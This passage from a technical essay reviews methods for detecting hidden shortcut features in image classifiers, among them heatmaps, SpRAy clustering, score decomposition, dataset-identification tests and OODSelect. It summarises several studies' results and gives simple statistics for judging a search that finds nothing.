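The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which is how much the score changes when one pixel changes. Here the gradient is w/N at every pixel, so the map is blank. Other heatmaps multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives wxᵢ/N. The result is a copy of the photograph, including the outline of the tank. A developer could easily mistake that outline for proof that the classifier uses the tank.

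Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class in each training set. To check that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They kept networks for which more than 85% of the images switched, and compared them with normal networks, for which fewer than 10% did.

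Four heatmap methods marked the hospital tag fairly well when it was in the picture. On the hand X-rays, the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps for the normal networks, which did not use the tag, also tended to mark it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which is the one of the three shortcuts most like a change in the light.

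A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, three of the four methods gave rather different maps for the two kinds of network, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. The difference is little help in practice, because the developer has no normal network to compare theirs with.

The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. In TCAV, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how strongly the score for a class responds to it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but it did not detect the blur. When they supplied only examples of other concepts, it gave no sign of the shortcut. The other method, which ranks the training images by their influence on an output, helps only if the user starts from an image that contains the shortcut.

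Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
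|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked without a warning, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. That is a strict reading. Among people who received no warning, those who saw heatmaps gave the network with the shortcut a 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. So the heatmaps probably made people slightly more cautious, though not enough to keep the faulty network out of use. The influential training images lowered the normal network's rating as much as the faulty one's.

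Branwen's expectation is therefore reasonable for a visible mark in one part of the picture, if someone examines images that contain it, but much less so for brightness, focus or the colour of the light.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A few sensible heatmaps don't show that a classifier has no shortcut, since the shortcut may be missing from those images. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. It calculates the similarity of each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as

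exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps become more different. It then looks for clusters of similar maps. In a collection of handwritten digits where half of the zeros were red and all other digits white, the zeros formed one cluster that the network recognised by colour and another that it recognised by shape. SpRAy can also use maps from the network's later layers, where brightness and shape may be easier to separate than in the pixels.

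*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on nine datasets with a known shortcut. The shortcuts included the brightness of the background, a watermark, the colour cast of a hospital's microscope slides and, in a hair-colour task, the person's gender. For four of the datasets, including both versions of the hair-colour task, Delzer and Bender couldn't get clusters good enough to label which images contained the shortcut. Some of the other clusters took a lot of tuning to find, and they doubt that somebody who didn't already know the shortcut would have found them. Still, SpRAy did produce usable labels for the background brightness, which would be hard to identify from single heatmaps.

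The study also shows that it is hard to confirm a suspicion with few images. Eight of the datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and in at least one class, 98% of the images had the usual value of the shortcut. That left two validation images in each rare combination of class and shortcut, so the accuracy for that combination could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of those two images lowered the average accuracy over the four combinations by 12.5 percentage points.

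On one set of microscope slides, the network classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly. The two errors were the only images of one rare combination, so the average accuracy over the four combinations was 75%. On a balanced test set of 6,800 images, accuracy was 55.3%. Delzer and Bender had kept the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy, which favours versions that happen to get the few rare images right.

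They then used the validation images to choose between versions of several methods for removing the shortcut. One method scored 79.6% on the balanced test set of squares when it used correct labels for the shortcut, but 86.8% when it used SpRAy's imperfect ones. Better labels should not make a method worse, and the researchers think the most likely reason is that two images are too few for choosing between versions. A developer who suspects a shortcut should therefore collect more of the rare images before deciding anything. Estimating an accuracy of 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 independent images.

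The most consistent method in the study was developed by Bender and colleagues. A generator alters pictures, and a teacher judges the changes. The method needs no labels for the shortcut, and it had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets when the other methods used correct labels. Bender worked on both the method and the comparison, so a test by another group would be useful.

### Taking the class score apart

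Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet for shortcuts that nobody had listed. Their method splits the score for a class into parts and shows a person what each part responds to. In the last step of the network, the score for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ,

where the φⱼ(x) are the 2,048 numbers that the network has computed from the image, the wₖⱼ are the weights for the class and bₖ is a constant. The researchers calculated the products wₖⱼφⱼ(x) for every training image of the class. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of these products that vary most between images. This lets them write the score as

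fₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one component. Unlike the information that a probe finds, each α is part of the score, so a component with a large α does affect the output.

To make a component visible, they changed the pixels of a plain grey image to increase α. In an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they used one trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to the pixels. They did this for the 128 components that varied most, and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps for all six. The component counted as a shortcut if all of these pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 shortcuts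 in 233 classes remained.

One shortcut was the feeder in pictures of hummingbirds. It was fully visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. For freight cars the shortcut was graffiti, and for koalas it was eucalyptus leaves.

Neuhaus and colleagues then checked whether the shortcut alone was enough to make a network output the class. They sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by α and looked among the top ones for pictures that showed the shortcut without the object. Their network and three ordinary ones all assigned many of these pictures to the class, from 77 for hummingbirds to 179 for freight cars. Where OpenImages had too few suitable pictures, as with feeders, they added some from Flickr. The networks even output "hummingbird" for bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. ImageNet's own test set can't reveal this error unless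 it includes feeders without hummingbirds.

These are real photographs, so the errors can't come from cutting, pasting or editing. The researchers collected 75 such images for each of 100 shortcuts and used them to test other networks. They used the AUC to measure how well a network's score for the class separated these images from images of the class. The average AUC was 0.63 for the network they had searched and 0.80 to 0.88 for several more accurate ones trained on the same ImageNet images. But they had chosen only images that at least two of four networks got wrong, so these figures exaggerate how often the shortcuts cause errors in ordinary photographs and are better suited to comparing networks.

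The developers of the pedestrian detector could likewise sort their empty street scenes by each component of the "pedestrian" score and look at the top ones. If these all showed a lit shop window, the window would be a candidate. However, the method can miss a shortcut that every image of a class shares, as in the tank story. Principal component analysis describes how images of a class differ from their average, so if every tank photograph is equally dark, the darkness ends up in the constant, where nobody looks for it. A person also has to recognise the shortcut in the pictures, which is easy for a feeder but may be impossible for a slight change of focus.

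### Predicting which collection an image came from

In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset". They mixed images from several collections and trained a model to predict which collection each image came from. The collection's name is a proxy for every difference between the collections, so nobody has to list them first.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated this with much larger and more varied collections. They trained a network on a million images from each of three collections of web images, and it identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. With six collections it identified 69.2%, against 16.7% by chance. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers still reached 72.4% on the first three.

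As a control, they divided a single collection at random into several "datasets". A network could tell these apart only by memorising individual images, which became harder with more training images. With the real collections, training on more images improved accuracy on new images, so the network must have found general differences between the collections.

Developers can also train a network to distinguish weekday images from weekend images. As with a probe, they should use only images with the same label. They should test the network on new dates, because it may have learned to recognise one particular Saturday. To look for traces of individual dates instead, they need training and test images from the same dates, but should keep near-copies together in one set or the other.

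High accuracy shows that the images contain cues to the day, but not that the detector uses them, because only the network in this game is trained to find them. Liu and He got 78% from a network trained without the names of the collections, except for a final layer that they added for the game. So a network can pick up such information without being trained to, though its output does not necessarily depend on it. The differences between days may also be legitimate, such as more children at weekends.

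A low accuracy can be more useful, because it limits how much any classifier's output could depend on the day. Suppose the detector's hit rate is 95% on weekdays and 80% at weekends. Someone could then guess the day of a pedestrian image by answering "weekday" whenever the detector outputs "yes". With equal numbers of both, the guesses would be right for (95 + 20)/2 = 57.5% of the images. In general, if a is the best accuracy that any method could reach on these images, then

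difference in hit rates ≤ 2a − 1.

If a is 51%, the hit rates can differ by at most 2 points for any cue, including cues nobody has thought of. But developers know only how well their own network did. A score of 51% is therefore good evidence against large differences but doesn't rule them out, because a better network might detect cues that theirs missed.

### Subsets on which better classifiers do worse

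Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT looked for shortcuts by comparing thousands of classifiers. When researchers train many classifiers in one setting and test them in another, those that do best in the first usually also do best in the second. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this average pattern can hide large groups of images for which the reverse is true. Many have taken the average pattern as a sign that shortcuts are rarely harmful.

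For example, suppose classifier A is more accurate than classifier B at the crossing where both were trained. At a new crossing, the developers test them on 800 daytime images and 200 night-time images. A classifies 95% of the daytime images and 40% of the night-time images correctly, while B classifies 85% and 60% correctly. Overall, A scores 84% and B 80%, so A still looks better, but it is 20 percentage points less accurate than B at night.

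The researchers' method, OODSelect, finds such groups without using the time or any other record. It looks for a set S of images from the new setting that minimises

corr(accuracy in the first setting, accuracy on S),

where the correlation is across all the classifiers. It starts by giving every image a weight between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation, with a penalty that keeps the set close to a chosen size.

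They applied this to Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, training 2,980 networks on pictures from three locations and testing them on a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all the test images, but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 (16%). The images outside the subset resembled the training images, with bobcats in the middle of the picture in daylight. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, which cameras take in the dark. The search thus identified time of day as a candidate without using the time at which each picture was taken.

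On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays. Some other collections had much smaller subsets of this kind.

Anyone who searches thousands of images for a pattern may find one by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of networks and calculating the correlation with another. The result also held when the two groups used different types of network, though the correlation was weaker. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero for the images that the networks most often got wrong, so the subsets they chose are not simply the hardest images.

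A negative correlation could still have other causes. For example, if the second hospital labels some conditions differently, a network that has learned the first hospital's rules well will disagree with those labels more often. The method also tests a collection of images and a population of networks, not one finished classifier.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages come from the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between classifiers, so the classifier that is best on average will often do reasonably well on such a subset. The result is a good reason to look beyond the average, but it doesn't show that the best classifier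 is usually the worst for these images.

The search also produces a set of images without naming the variable that distinguishes them. The researchers gave a language model captions of the images and had it suggest what distinguished the subsets. For the camera traps it suggested frost, motion blur, extreme weather and glare, but the researchers found such descriptions unreliable. Developers who have kept records of each image's hour, date and camera can first check whether these differ between the subset and the rest. They will also have to train fewer networks than the study, which trained up to 4,200 for a single collection.

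### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are trained on images and text. Some, like CLIP, can classify an image without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a hummingbird". CLIP's embeddings contain information about the hour, so its outputs could depend on the hour too.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on their subsets. Models that did better in the first setting also did better on the subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign that the models don't use shortcuts. The models had not been trained specifically on images from the first setting, so there was no reason to expect that they had learned its shortcuts. Their training data might also have included all of these public images, in which case neither setting was new to them.

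Some evidence suggests that training on captions leaves many shortcuts in place. Neuhaus and colleagues tested three versions of the ConvNeXt-L network on their images of feeders, graffiti and the like. The average AUC was 0.80 for the version trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 0.88 for one pretrained on two billion captioned images and 0.91 for one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The developers had fine-tuned both pretrained versions on the 1,000 classes, so these results don't show how well a model would do if it answered questions about pictures in words.

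The search methods differ in how well they would transfer to these models:

- Photographs that show a suspected cue without the object need only the model's outputs, so a tester can use them with any model, including one on another company's servers.
- Taking the score apart should work for models like CLIP, because the score is a sum of products of the image's embedding and the text's embedding. The text's embedding takes the place of the weights. A model that writes its answer has no single set of weights for each class.
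- Heatmaps require access to the model's internal calculations, and there is no reason to expect them to reveal a change in the light any better than they do in ordinary classifiers.
- Predicting which collection an image came from works on the images alone. But it can show which cues were available in training only if the tester has the training images, which for many of these models are not public.
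- OODSelect needs many models trained on the same known images, so it transfers worst.

### When a search finds nothing

How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the same search finds shortcuts that somebody has planted. Suppose p is the probability, before the search, that the classifier depends on a hidden shortcut. Let d be the share of planted shortcuts that the search detects, and f the share of sound classifiers for which it gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

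p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

In the study by Delzer and Bender, SpRAy gave usable clusters for five of the nine datasets. If we treat this as a detection rate of 5/9 and ignore false alarms, a clean result lowers a suspicion of 30% to 16%. With only nine datasets, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 21% to 86%, so the remaining suspicion could be anywhere from 25% to 6%. Some of the nine are versions of the same dataset, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The detection rate for an unknown shortcut is probably lower, because Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for. However, somebody might notice a shortcut even in clusters too rough for labelling images.

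Developers can measure the detection rate of their own search with positive controls, which are detectors with a planted shortcut, as long as the searcher doesn't know which detectors have one. The study with 200 participants showed that a warning about the shortcut can change the result. The planted shortcuts should also resemble the ones that the developers fear, because a high detection rate for one kind is little evidence of a high rate for another.

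Suppose the search finds all 20 planted tags, but only 4 of 20 planted changes in the colour of the light. By the formula for failing days, the search could still miss up to 14% of such tags. If it then finds nothing in the real detector, a 30% probability of a hidden tag falls to 6% or less, while a 30% probability that the detector depends on the colour of evening light falls only to about 26%.
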